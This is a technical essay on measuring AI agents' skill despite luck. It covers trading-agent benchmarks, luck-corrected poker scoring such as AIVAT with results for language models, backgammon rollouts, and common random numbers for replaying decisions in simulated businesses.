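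Wang's other swap test keeps the run's daily portfolio weights and replaces each holding with a random stock from the same sector, 200 times. The agents' returns ranked at the 48th percentile on average among the random portfolios, so this test showed no skill in stock selection either.

### Knowledge of the future

An agent with access to tomorrow's news will beat random stocks and have a high alpha, so the simulator has to withhold future news. Wang tested a rule that trades on headlines about earnings and company forecasts. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade, because it traded at the 4 p.m. price on news published that evening. When the simulator released each headline at its actual time and filled orders at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

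Models can also recall past market moves from their training data. Without being given any data, GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how individual stocks had moved in 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For moves after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25. Showing agents real names and dates didn't improve their stock selection in rta-bench-1. In the follow-up study, however, the same model, given only a company's ticker and the dates, correctly predicted the direction of 59.2% of earnings reactions before its training cutoff and 53.3% after it.

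In *From Knowing to Doing* (May 2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues tested ten models on Chinese stocks with the company codes and dates hidden. To check whether models could still recognize the stocks, they asked ten models to identify them from the same data. Even with five guesses per stock, the best model was right only 10.2% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues use a different method from Wang's to separate exposure from selection. For each day, they estimate how much of every stock's return came from the market and from nine characteristics, such as recent momentum and volatility. The rest is the company-specific return. An agent's selection alpha is the sum of these company-specific returns, weighted by how much of each stock it held that day. The next table shows the top six models by return from January 2024 to April 2026.

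| Model | Total return | Selection alpha | Rank by return | Rank by selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | −0.7% | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | −14.9% | 2 | 6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | −4.7% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +0.2% | 4 | 1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | −7.4% | 5 | 4 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | −13.7% | 6 | 5 |

The first five models beat the Chinese index, which gained 36.9%, but only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive selection alpha, and it was barely above zero. The rest of their gains came from exposures an investor could have had without choosing individual stocks.

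The two rankings differ less than Zhu and colleagues suggest when they say that the rankings diverge sharply. The bottom four models keep their places, and the rank correlation across all ten is 0.83. GPT-5.5 falls from second to sixth, but probably mostly because of one or more poor runs. The total returns are medians over several runs, while the selection figures are averages, and GPT-5.5 is already fifth by the average returns in the selection analysis before any exposure is removed.

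The selection alphas were published without standard errors. If they are as noisy as Wang's, each has a standard error of about 11 points over this period. Chance could then explain the 15-point gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but not the −77.8% of Kimi K2.6, which came last.

### A winner with five rounds

The benchmark *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, June 2026) found a more basic problem with rankings by return. Five models managed US share portfolios for a year in 26 two-week rounds, each either as a committee of agents or as a single agent. Performance was measured by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. A committee using Qwen3-235B had a ratio of 9.82, three times that of any other entry, and beat all eight simple strategies in the comparison.

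It had completed only 5 of the 26 rounds. In the others, the model kept calling the same analysis tools until it ran out of working memory. Over ten weeks, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2.3. The index had a ratio of 2.29 that year, so an agent exactly as good as the index could easily have a ratio anywhere from −2 to 7 over ten weeks. A ratio of 9.82 is outside that range, but the rounds a model finishes aren't a random sample of the year. A tester should score every agent over the same dates and leave its portfolio unchanged in any round it fails to complete.

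The complete runs were also hard to rank. Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.42 across repeated runs of one entry. The top two reliable entries, with five runs each, were only 0.22 apart, and confirming a gap that small would take about 57 runs of each. When Qu and Chen removed parts of an agent, such as its memory or its news feed, the Sharpe ratio never changed by clearly more than the noise.

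All of this happened in a year when the index rose 27% and never fell more than 8.9% from its peak. Qu and Chen point out that such a market rewards agents that take large risks, and that a ranking by return would put them ahead of more careful ones.

### Other histories

One way to make up for the shortage of market history is to test agents on invented futures. *FORESIGHT-9* (Luo, Hong et al., 2026) ranked four trading agents on real prices from 2020 to 2026, then ran them through nine invented futures lasting until 2035, with events such as a debt crisis or a pandemic. The median rank correlation between the historical ranking and the rankings in the invented futures was −0.8, and the agent that ranked first on real prices came first in only one future.

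This is weaker evidence than it looks because there are only four agents. A random order has a one-in-six chance of a correlation of −0.8 or lower, and an agent picked at random would come first in about two futures out of nine. The comparison with simple rules is more informative. Splitting the money equally among the 15 available assets and regularly rebalancing beat 31 of the 36 runs.

The invented prices, like the real ones, don't respond to what the agent buys. This is reasonable for one account of $100,000. The human managers' portfolios averaged $573 million, so their trades could have moved prices. To check for this, Akepanidtaworn and colleagues ignored the first seven days after each trade, when the price might still be recovering from it. The loss from selling, measured after a year, was then 0.90%, much the same as before. But if thousands of accounts used the same model and bought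 the same stock at once, they would move its price, and the recorded prices would no longer show what the trade would have earned.

Even a small trade changes the agent's own account, because money spent on a bank's shares this week can't buy anything else next week. The swap tests leave out this effect. It is much larger in a simulated shop, where choosing another supplier changes the stock, the prices and the customers from then on. No record shows what would have happened with the other supplier, so the tester has to replay the simulation from that point, as researchers do with positions in backgammon.

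## Poker: subtracting the luck of the cards

The odds of the next card from a shuffled deck can be calculated, unlike the true odds of tomorrow's share prices, which nobody knows. In poker, a tester can therefore work out how much a lucky card added to a player's score and subtract it. Researchers developed this method because luck made matches between programs and people extremely long.

The usual test game is two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The standard unit is the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. According to *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), professionals consider that a huge margin, but the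 result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

In a similar game that Burch and colleagues measured, the result of one hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. With that much variation, the average over 80,000 hands has a standard error of roughly 13/√80,000 = 0.046 big blinds per hand, or 4.6 per 100 hands, so a loss of 9 per 100 hands is only about two standard errors from zero. Two years later, four professionals played 120,000 hands against another program, Libratus. Schmid (2021) recounts in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that this match did produce a significant result, but it took 20 days.

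### One card

Suppose a player bets 100 chips, the opponent matches them, and one card is still to come. The player has an 80% chance of winning the 200-chip pot, so the bet gains 0.8 × 200 − 100 = 60 chips on average, although the player will actually either win or lose 100.

If the player wins, the luck term is 100 − 60 = +40. If the player loses, it is −100 − 60 = −160. The luck term averages zero because 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 160 = 0. Subtracting it from the result leaves +60 either way. Without the subtraction, results have a standard deviation of 80 chips, and a tester would need 256 such hands to reduce the standard error to 5 chips.

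### Control variates and the advantage sum

The luck term here is an example of a control variate, a quantity whose average the tester knows and which tends to rise and fall with the score. If *v* is the score, *w* is the control variate and ω is the known average of *w*, the adjusted score is

v̂ = v − c × (w − ω)

for some fixed weight *c*. The subtracted part averages zero, so v̂ has the same average as *v*. Its variance is

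Var(v̂) = Var(v) + c² × Var(w) − 2c × Cov(v, w)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how closely the two quantities move together. The best weight is c = Cov(v, w)/Var(w), which leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original variance, where ρ is the correlation between *v* and *w*. A correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance. It takes a correlation of about 0.95 to cut the number of hands to a tenth.

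A whole hand of poker has several chance events, and Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, combine them into one control variate. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far in the hand, and V(h) a guess at the player's final result from there. When card *e* arrives, with known probability p(e|h), its luck is

L(h,e) = V(h,e) − Σ p(e′|h) × V(h,e′)

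where the sum runs over every card e′ that could have come. The adjusted score, which they call the advantage sum, is the end score minus the luck of every card. The earlier split of a score into decisions and luck required the true value function. Here V can be any guess, provided the tester fixes it before seeing the results.

The proof is short. Take any point *h* where a card is about to come. The average of L over the possible cards is

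Σ p(e|h) × V(h,e) − Σ p(e′|h) × V(h,e′) = 0

because the two sums are the same. This holds at every such point, however the players got there, so each luck term averages zero over all possible hands. The sum of the luck terms therefore also averages zero, and subtracting it can't change the average score. The argument never uses the accuracy of V. It does need the right card probabilities, and a V that doesn't depend on which card came.

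A poor guess makes the adjusted score noisier without biasing it. The next table uses the hand with an 80% chance of winning.

| V after a winning card | V after a losing card | Adjusted score, win | Adjusted score, loss | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 (correct) | −100 (correct) | +60 | +60 | +60 | 0 |
| +60 | −100 | +68 | +28 | +60 | 16 |
| 0 | 0 | +100 | −100 | +60 | 80 |
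| −100 | +100 | +140 | −260 | +60 | 160 |

A value function that is always zero leaves the score unchanged, and one that is the exact negative of the true value function doubles the noise. Zinkevich and colleagues also prove that the true value function gives the lowest variance of any unbiased adjustment.

They tested the method on limit hold'em, a version with fixed bet sizes, using a value function based on an expert's betting rules. In a match between an expert and a program, showing that the expert was ahead took about 800 hands of raw winnings but only about 100 hands of adjusted scores.

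The adjusted score is a fair grade for a player's decisions only when averaged over many hands, because V depends on cards the player couldn't see. A player who folds a strong hand gains credit when the opponent holds a stronger one and loses credit when the opponent holds a weaker one.

Writing a good value function by hand is difficult. In *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, White and Bowling (2009) fitted one to past hands, choosing the V that gave the adjusted scores the lowest variance. They trained their method, MIVAT, on 450,000 hands and tested it on 50,000 others. In two-player limit hold'em it cut the standard deviation from 5.67 to 2.39, nearly as much as the expert's rules did. The reductions were proportionally smaller in no-limit hold'em (42.3 to 32.4) and six-player limit (28.0 to 22.9).

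### What AIVAT adds

MIVAT corrects only for the cards. Good poker players also randomize their actions, because an opponent can exploit someone who bluffs only in certain situations. Whether a particular bluff comes up is a kind of agent sampling noise. Burch and colleagues' method, AIVAT, removes much of this noise when the tester knows the agent's probability of choosing each action.

Suppose an agent bluffs 25% of the time in some situation, and V is +20 for a bluff and 0 for a check (no bet). The average is 0.25 × 20 = +5. AIVAT subtracts 15 from the agent's score if it bluffs and adds 5 if it checks. The earlier proof still applies, with the agent's probabilities in place of the card probabilities. This correction doesn't raise the expected score of an agent that bluffs too often, because the average uses the agent's own bluffing rate.

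AIVAT also averages over the private cards the agent could have held. The opponent can't see those cards, so it would have acted the same way whatever they were. Suppose the agent makes a large bet on the last round, the opponent calls, and the loser pays the winner 200 chips. Given the agent's strategy and the betting so far, there is a 60% chance the agent holds the better hand and a 40% chance it is bluffing. AIVAT starts from 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 200 = +40 chips, whatever the agent actually held.

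Burch and colleagues tried the method on a million hands in which a no-limit program played against itself. The big blind was 2 chips. A win rate of 0.1 chips a hand is then 5 big blinds per 100 hands, which is about what a strong professional earns, according to Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. To estimate such a rate to within ±0.1 chips with 95% confidence, a tester needs 1.96 × SD/√n = 0.1, so

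n = (1.96 × SD / 0.1)²

| Method | Standard deviation per hand | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chips | 25.96 | 259,000 |
| Card corrections (MIVAT) | 21.29 | 174,000 |
| MIVAT plus averaging over hidden cards | 16.07 | 99,000 |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 25,000 |

AIVAT achieved this with a crude value function, taken from a much smaller version of the game in which most card situations were indistinguishable. In Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker with one private card each, an almost perfect value function cut the standard deviation by 99.8%. The reduction was 75% when the opponent called or raised at random, because the value function was based on sensible play by the opponent. In that match, also correcting for the opponent's choices made the scores slightly noisier.

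A better value function helps in the full game too. The program DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in 2016 and calculated detailed values for each situation as it played. Schmid reports that its raw win rate was 492 ± 220 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and that the AIVAT estimate was 486 ± 40. Narrowing the raw interval that much would have taken about 30 times as many hands. The adjusted scores were precise enough to show that DeepStack was beating ten of the eleven professionals who finished their 3,000 hands. It was also ahead of the eleventh, but that lead was not statistically significant.

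### Duplicate deals

A simpler remedy is to play every deal twice, with the players swapping seats and cards the second time. A player who gets a pair of aces in one hand faces them in the other. Bridge clubs have long done something similar, comparing pairs of players who hold the same cards at different tables.

If an agent's results in the two hands have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

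σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

where σ is the standard deviation of one hand. For two unrelated hands, ρ is zero and pairing gains nothing. If the two players behave identically, ρ is −1 and the results cancel exactly. In practice, a different bet early in the hand can change the size of the pot or end the hand before the later cards appear, so the cancellation is only partial. With ρ = −0.3, for example, pairing saves 30% of the hands.

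People also remember the cards, so the organisers of the Claudico and Libratus matches used pairs of professionals in separate rooms. One professional held the cards that the program held against the other. Schmid describes the improvement as modest, and the Claudico result was barely significant even with this precaution. Programs retain no record of the cards if the tester clears their memory, and Softmax uses duplicate pairs on its poker ladder for AI programs.

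*Baseline* (Davidson, 2013) replaces the second player with a stand-in, using any available program's games against itself as a control variate. In a fair game, the program's true average against itself is zero, so any profit it makes on a set of deals is luck, and the tester can subtract a suitable share of it from the real player's score. This works even without a value function. However, White and Bowling warn that a similar method for blackjack tends to punish near-optimal decisions too heavily when they turn out badly.

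### A program that lost chips and was probably winning

In 2019 the program Pluribus played 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit hold'em against five professionals at a time. The thirteen professionals who took part had each won at least $1 million playing poker. Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Brown and Sandholm used AIVAT to correct for luck and concluded in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that Pluribus was winning 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

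The two figures are consistent. The raw loss had a standard error of 88, so it was less than one standard error from zero, and the researchers could learn almost nothing from it. The adjusted figure had a standard error of 25. To reach that precision with raw results, they would have needed about 124,000 hands, or nearly 700 hours at the professionals' pace of 180 hands an hour.

The evidence that Pluribus was winning is good but not overwhelming. Its adjusted win rate was 1.9 standard errors above zero, which is significant in the one-sided test Brown and Sandholm used (p = 0.028) but not quite significant in a two-sided test. There is further support from a second experiment, in which two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost at an average rate of 33, with a standard error of 15. In that experiment, the researchers also replayed each hand with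 another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted that copy's result from the human's, as in Davidson's method.

Brown and Sandholm had set the number of hands at 10,000, so they left out the 13 extra hands that the professionals played. Including them would have raised the program's adjusted win rate from 47.7 to 50.9. This 7% change shows how much a few large pots still affect the average after the correction.

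AIVAT couldn't rank the individual professionals in the same way, because nobody knows how likely a person is to bluff. Their pay still depended on a luck-adjusted win rate. Each earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand and learned their adjusted win rate only after the experiment.

### Language models at the poker table

GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training, released a benchmark for language models in March 2026. Each model plays 5,000 hands against the company's own program, GTO Wizard AI, which is stronger than any human player. The models get a text description of the hand and no tools. The next table gives win rates in big blinds per 100 hands.

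| Player | Raw win rate | Luck-adjusted win rate | Standard error of adjusted rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 | $1,041 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 | $1,915 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 | $323 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 | $72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −53.2 | −41.4 | 6.4 | $59 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 | $612 |
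| A program that always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 | – |

Measured by raw chips won, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat a superhuman poker program. After the correction for the luck of the cards, both lost at more than three times the rate at which a strong professional wins, and both losses were more than four standard errors from zero.

Provost and colleagues publish each part of the correction to GPT-5.4's profit. AIVAT uses the known strategy of its opponent, GTO Wizard AI, which works because one player's loss is the other's gain. Averaging over the cards that GTO Wizard AI could have held reduces GPT-5.4's win rate from +29.1 to +5.5. Subtracting 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for luck in the opponent's choices leaves −17.8.

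The correction doesn't settle whether GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 ranks first. They are 1.8 big blinds apart, and the standard error of that gap is 4.8. If the gap is real, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 280,000 hands from each model and cost roughly $165,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly worse than GPT-5.3, by 3.9 standard errors. Grok 4's results can't be distinguished from those of a program that folds every hand.

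In the benchmark's main results, the ± error bars show one standard error for the GPT-5 models but about two for most of the others. This makes the GPT-5 results look about twice as certain as they should compared with those models.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* states that AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed tenfold, but *PokerSkill* (2026), which used the same test, estimates a reduction of about thirtyfold. The results of the nine best models fit the higher estimate better, because their raw and adjusted win rates typically differ by 23 big blinds per 100 hands, and the adjusted rates have standard errors of about 4. By that estimate, it would take 150,000 raw hands to match the precision of 5,000 adjusted ones. *PokerSkill* calculates that playing those raw hands would cost $10,500 to $45,000 for each version of an agent.

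Adjusted scores let a tester stop after far fewer hands, but stopping that early can raise the risk of a false positive. In *AV-AIVAT* (2026), the correction cut the variance by a median factor of 54 across 15 sets of no-limit hands. One stopping rule needed only about 57 adjusted hands to estimate the win rate to within half a big blind per hand, while 4,000 to 5,000 raw hands weren't enough. But the rule relies on a large-sample approximation, and its false-positive rate averaged 12.4% on adjusted scores, compared with about 1.8% on raw ones. A few dozen hands may include none of the rare large pots that account for much of the remaining variance.

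Even a precise win rate measures play against only one opponent. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to the other player, so it never exploits predictable play. Before the shared cards appeared, GPT-5.3 re-raised only when it had one of the best hands, and an observant opponent could have exploited this by folding. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock will break even on average against someone who chooses at random, so correcting for luck wouldn't reveal the weakness.

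### A value function fitted to the results

The proof that the correction averages zero assumes that V is fixed in advance. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, showed what can happen when it isn't by letting a computer adjust V separately for every situation that occurred in the 10,000 Pluribus hands, or could have occurred with a different card.

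When the computer searched for the V that minimised the variance, all fourteen players appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand, about twenty times what poker players consider an immense win rate. They cannot all have won, because every chip one player wins is lost by another. Yet the results looked extremely precise, with most of the standard errors below 0.07 big blinds per hand. When the computer instead searched for the V that made a given player's win or loss most significant, it could produce both a win and a loss for every player, all with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰.

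Suppose the tester has seen the hand with an 80% chance of winning only once, and the player lost it. The tester then sets V at 0 for a winning card and −1,000 for a losing one. The average is −200, so the losing card counts as 800 chips of bad luck and the adjusted score is −100 + 800 = +700. Over many hands this V would still give the right average, because each win would score 100 − 200 = −100. But the tester chose it knowing that the only such hand in the data was a loss. In a real match, most sequences of cards and bets occur only once, so the tester could choose V this way for almost every hand.

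A tester could accidentally do a milder version of this by trying several value functions and reporting the one with the smallest error bar. Kim and Sandholm advise testers to choose the value function V before looking at the evaluation data. They know of no published result that broke this rule, and they stress that the original Pluribus analysis was correct.

Another safe option is to fit V on some hands and apply it to others, as White and Bowling did. Kim and Sandholm tried this by splitting the Pluribus hands into ten parts and scoring each part with a V learned from the rest. Without access to Pluribus's strategy, they could correct only for the cards. White and Bowling's method reduced the standard error from 88 for raw chips to 85, while Kim and Sandholm's version increased it to 99. Giving less weight to hands where V was uncertain brought it down to 75. This weighted version needs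 about 27% fewer hands than raw chips; the 43% saving they report is relative to their unweighted version. The weighting can introduce a bias, which they estimate at 3 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

### The same correction in a simulated business

White and Bowling point out that the method can also be used outside card games. In any simulator, each call to the random number generator can count as a chance event, and the tester can compare V before and after it. To use the method, a business simulator would need known probabilities for its random events, a log of those events with the state of the business at the time, and a usable value function.

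Suppose a delivery to a simulated shop has a 10% chance of arriving late. V, the shop's estimated final balance, is $9,000 if the delivery is on time and $8,700 if it is late, so its average is $8,970. The tester adds $270 to the score after a late delivery and subtracts $30 after one that is on time. For an event with many possible outcomes, such as a day's demand, the tester can estimate the average by drawing a hundred other values from the same distribution and averaging V over them. The correction still averages zero, because the real draw and the extra draws have the same distribution.

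In a simulator with fixed rules, such as CEO-Bench, the probabilities are in the code. They are harder to obtain when another language model plays the suppliers or customers. The tester could ask that model for several replies to the same message and average V over them, but would have to pay for every reply.

The agent's own randomness is a bigger obstacle. A poker program can list the probability of each action, but a language model may reach the same order for 50 cans through too many chains of reasoning for anyone to add up their probabilities. Without the probability of each action, the tester can correct only for the simulator's luck. If that luck accounts for half the variance between runs, even a perfect value function can at most halve the number of runs needed. A model that derails in only some runs will still have noisy scores.

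A simple rule-based program can play thousands of simulated years with very little compute, and the tester can fit the value function V to those runs before testing any language model. V will be less accurate for an agent with a very different strategy, but it will not favour or penalise that agent on average.

A tester who has no value function can use Davidson's approach by running the rule-based program on the same world seeds as the agent. The program's average score over thousands of seeds gives ω, and its score on each test seed gives *w*. If the agent's scores correlate at 0.7 with the program's, the best weight removes 49% of the variance, so about half as many runs are enough. The tester should set that weight using earlier runs, for the same reason as with V. Davidson reduced variance in a mock advertising auction, and Sodomka, Collins and Gini (2007), in *Efficient Statistical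 Methods for Evaluating Trading Agent Performance*, built a tool to control the random differences between games in a supply-chain simulation.

Unlike the stand-in, a full value function can account for a danger that never materialised. Suppose an agent's only supplier has a 1% chance of going bankrupt each month, and the bankruptcy would cost the business $5,000. In every month that the supplier survives, the tester subtracts 0.01 × $5,000 = $50 for good luck. An agent with a backup supplier might lose only $500, so the tester would subtract $5. The adjusted scores therefore reflect the difference in risk even if no supplier fails during the test.

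This depends on V correctly estimating the loss from the bankruptcy. If V puts the first agent's loss at $500 instead of $5,000, the tester subtracts $45 too little in each month without a bankruptcy. The average over all possible runs is still correct, because opposite errors in the rare runs with a bankruptcy offset these, but a test of five one-year runs has a 55% chance of including no bankruptcy.

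## Backgammon: replaying a decision many times from the same position

Correcting for luck makes a poker player's average more precise, but it doesn't show which decisions were mistakes. A tester can find those by returning to a decision and trying the alternatives, as backgammon programs have done since at least the 1990s.

In backgammon, two players each move 15 checkers around a board according to the roll of two dice. The first to take all their checkers off wins one point, or two or three if the opponent is far behind. The equity of a position is the number of points a player wins from it on average.

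### Rollouts

To evaluate a move, the program sets up the position, makes the move and plays the rest of the game many times with fresh dice, choosing the moves for both sides. This procedure is called a rollout, and its average result estimates the equity after the move. The program repeats the rollout for the other legal moves. A move's error is the difference between its equity and that of the best move.

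A rollout estimates the Q(s,a) used earlier to split a score into decisions and luck, with the program as the reference policy. The decision term in that split compares an action with the reference policy's average, while the error compares it with the best available action.

Tesauro and Galperin used rollouts to choose moves during play in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, a 1990s paper reposted in 2025. A typical position has about 20 legal moves, and the candidates often differ by only about 0.01 points. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that finding the best move takes 10,000 or more games per candidate. Dropping moves that fall clearly behind during the rollout, or that are practically as good as the leading move, cuts the total from hundreds of thousands of games to tens of thousands.

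Even 10,000 games per move may be too few to rank two close moves. Anthon's *GNU Backgammon Manual V1.00.0* gives an example of 100 games with 53 single wins, 31 single losses, 9 double wins, 6 double losses and 1 triple win, which have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. With that spread, 10,000 games per move would correctly rank two moves that differ by 0.01 points only 72% of the time. An 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference would take about 225,000 games per move.

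A rollout in GNU Backgammon, a free program, commonly consists of 1,296 games played from the same position. This is 36 × 36, so every combination of the first two rolls can occur exactly once, which removes the luck of those rolls. According to Anthon, a rollout of an early move takes from a couple of minutes to hours, depending on how well the program plays the rest of each game.

### Error per move

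Once rollouts have estimated the value of every legal move in a set of positions, grading any player's choices in those positions takes little computation. Tesauro and Galperin did this with about 800 positions, using rollouts by the program TD-Gammon. They tested several simple players, first without rollouts and then choosing moves by rollouts in which the same player continued the game.

| Player | Error per move | Error per move with rollouts |
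|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| Lin-2, about as good as a human beginner | 0.0665 | 0.0175 |
| Lin-1, a weak intermediate player | 0.040 | 0.0124 |
| Lin-3, a stronger version | 0.0291 | 0.0075 |

Without looking ahead, TD-Gammon had an error of 0.0120, so the test predicted that Lin-1 with rollouts would play about equally well. In 5,000 full games against TD-Gammon, Lin-1 with rollouts lost by an average of 0.01 points, with a standard error of about 0.02. At ten seconds a move, those games took about 350 hours on a 32-processor machine, while choosing moves in 800 positions takes a little over two hours.

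GNU Backgammon also calculates the error per move for ordinary matches, normally with a quick neural-network evaluation instead of full rollouts. According to Anthon, it rates an average error of 0.002 to 0.005 as "World Class", 0.012 to 0.018 as "Intermediate", and anything above 0.035 as "Awful!".

The program also calculates a luck-adjusted result, as in poker, using the equity after the best play of each roll as the value function.

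The two measures can disagree about who played better. The luck-adjusted result is unbiased even if the evaluations are poor, but error totals favour players who evaluate positions as the grader does. Anthon describes a match between two versions of GNU Backgammon, one that looks ahead and one that doesn't. If the version without lookahead also grades the match, it finds no errors in its own moves and rates itself the favourite, although it is the weaker player. Tesauro and Galperin were similarly suspicious of their best result because the network that achieved it had also produced the grades.

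### The same dice for both moves

Suppose a tester plays out moves A and B *n* times each, and a single game has a standard deviation of σ. If game 1 after A uses the same dice as game 1 after B, and so on, the two results in each pair will tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of ρ, the difference within one pair has variance σ² + σ² − 2ρσ². Averaging over *n* pairs gives

Var(mean of A − mean of B) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

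With separate dice, ρ is zero. A ρ of 0.9 cuts the variance to a tenth, so a tenth as many games give the same precision. In the example above, that means 22,500 games per move instead of 225,000. Giving two alternatives the same chance events is called the method of common random numbers. It doesn't bias the comparison, because the dice are still fair for each move. It increases the variance only when ρ is negative, meaning that rolls that help after one move tend to hurt after the other.

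GNU Backgammon generates up to 128 rolls for each game before a rollout begins, and game 275 always uses sequence 275. Each turn takes exactly one roll, so two rollouts that share these sequences get the same roll on the same turn. The correlation between their results still weakens as the games diverge, because a roll of 6-5 may be excellent in one position and unplayable in another.

### When the random numbers get out of step

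Most simulators don't use one random number per turn, so an extra order in one branch can change which random numbers all later events get, just as an extra tool call can in Sakib's back office. Each branch is still a fair simulation, but the correlation between them mostly disappears, even though both started from the same seed.

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes a case from disease modelling. A simulated vaccine with zero effect should not change the epidemic. But if the simulator draws a random number to decide whether the vaccine worked, every later infection and recovery gets a different number, and the epidemic unfolds differently. Someone testing business agents could run the same check by adding an event that draws a random number and has no effect. If the final balance changes, the extra draw has changed which random numbers later events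 receive.

Giving each component of the simulator its own random number stream, as suggested for CEO-Bench, only partly helps, because an extra customer still shifts the random numbers for all later customers in the same stream. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) solves this by using a separate stream for each type of decision, moving the stream to a predetermined new place at each time step, and assigning every simulated person a fixed position in it. In some of the paper's applications, this cut the number of simulations needed more than tenfold. Buffalo and colleagues calculate each random number directly from the seed and the name of the event, as Sakib's back-office simulator does. "Customer 12's budget on day 41" then gets the same number in both branches, whatever happened earlier.

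None of this controls the agent's own sampling. If two branches share the world's random events but the agent samples its answers independently, ρ can't exceed the luck share, which is the fraction of the variance that comes from the world. When that share is one half, common random numbers can at most halve the number of continuations needed.

A tester who controls the model's sampling can also try to match its word choices across the two branches. *Gradient Estimation for LLM-Embedded Simulation Optimization* (2026) does this by comparing the model's probabilities in each branch and sampling so that the choices agree as often as possible. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, calculates how often they can agree. If 18% of the probability has moved to different words, the best method picks the same word 82% of the time. At that rate, the chance that the next twenty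 words all match is about 2%, so the branches would soon make different decisions.

### A stock order on day 40

Suppose a shop agent has $3,000 on day 40 of a simulated year and pays $2,000 in advance for a bulk order. The supplier goes bankrupt on day 43, and the agent ends the year with $4,500. To grade the order, the tester restores the simulation to day 40, tries three orders, and runs the agent to the end of the year many times after each.

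| Order on day 40 | Average final balance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $8,300 | $400 |
| $1,000 | $8,700 | $0 |
| $300 | $8,000 | $700 |

The bulk order was a $400 mistake. The run ended $3,800 below the average for that order because of what happened afterwards, including the bankruptcy and the agent's later choices.

If one continuation has a standard deviation of $2,000, the formula for comparing two averages gives 7.84 × 2 × 2,000² × (1 − ρ) / 400² continuations per order. A full year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so one continuation through the 325 days after day 40 costs about $93.

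| Correlation | Continuations per order | Cost of comparing two orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 392 | $72,600 |
| 0.5 | 196 | $36,300 |
| 0.9 | 40 | $7,400 |

Because each decision must be replayed many times, a tester can grade only a few decisions in a run. To estimate the agent's average error, the tester should pick them at random, because picking decisions that came before large losses would make the agent look worse than it is.

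With few continuations, even a perfect decision will look like a mistake. If all three orders were equally good and each had 40 independent continuations, the highest of the three averages would typically be about $270 above the true value, and the agent's order would seem that much worse than the best. If the orders' results had a correlation of 0.9, this false gap would fall to about $85. The tester can remove this bias by using half the continuations to pick the best order and the other half to measure the gap.

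Stopping early also saves money. In Tesauro and Galperin's truncated rollouts, the program plays only 7 or 11 steps and then uses a neural network to estimate the equity. This was at least ten times as fast as playing to the end, partly because shorter continuations are less noisy. Anthon adds that errors in the estimate partly cancel when comparing two moves from the same position. They may not cancel in the shop, because the bulk order leaves much more unsold stock after 30 days than the small one, and a value function that overprices stock would bias the comparison towards the bulk order.

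### Saving the position and the agent's memory

A backgammon position fits on one line of text, but restoring day 40 of a simulated business requires the simulator's full state and everything the agent was working from: its instructions, the conversation so far, any summaries of older messages, and its notes. *SPROUT* (2026), a training method for coding agents, saves the files after every turn together with the matching conversation. *Returning to Development States* (2026) restores the machine but starts the agent with an empty conversation. This is useful for finding a new solution, but it would not grade the original agent's decision, because the new agent has different information.

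A saved conversation also lets graders of logs check whether a fact from 3,000 steps earlier was still in the agent's working memory when it decided.

If a simulator can't save its state, the tester can restart it and repeat the recorded actions up to the chosen point, as *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) does for two text-based simulators. This works only if the same actions always have the same effects. Repeating actions from a partly restored state is riskier because it can duplicate lasting effects (*Belayer*, 2026), such as leaving a shop with two copies of the same order.

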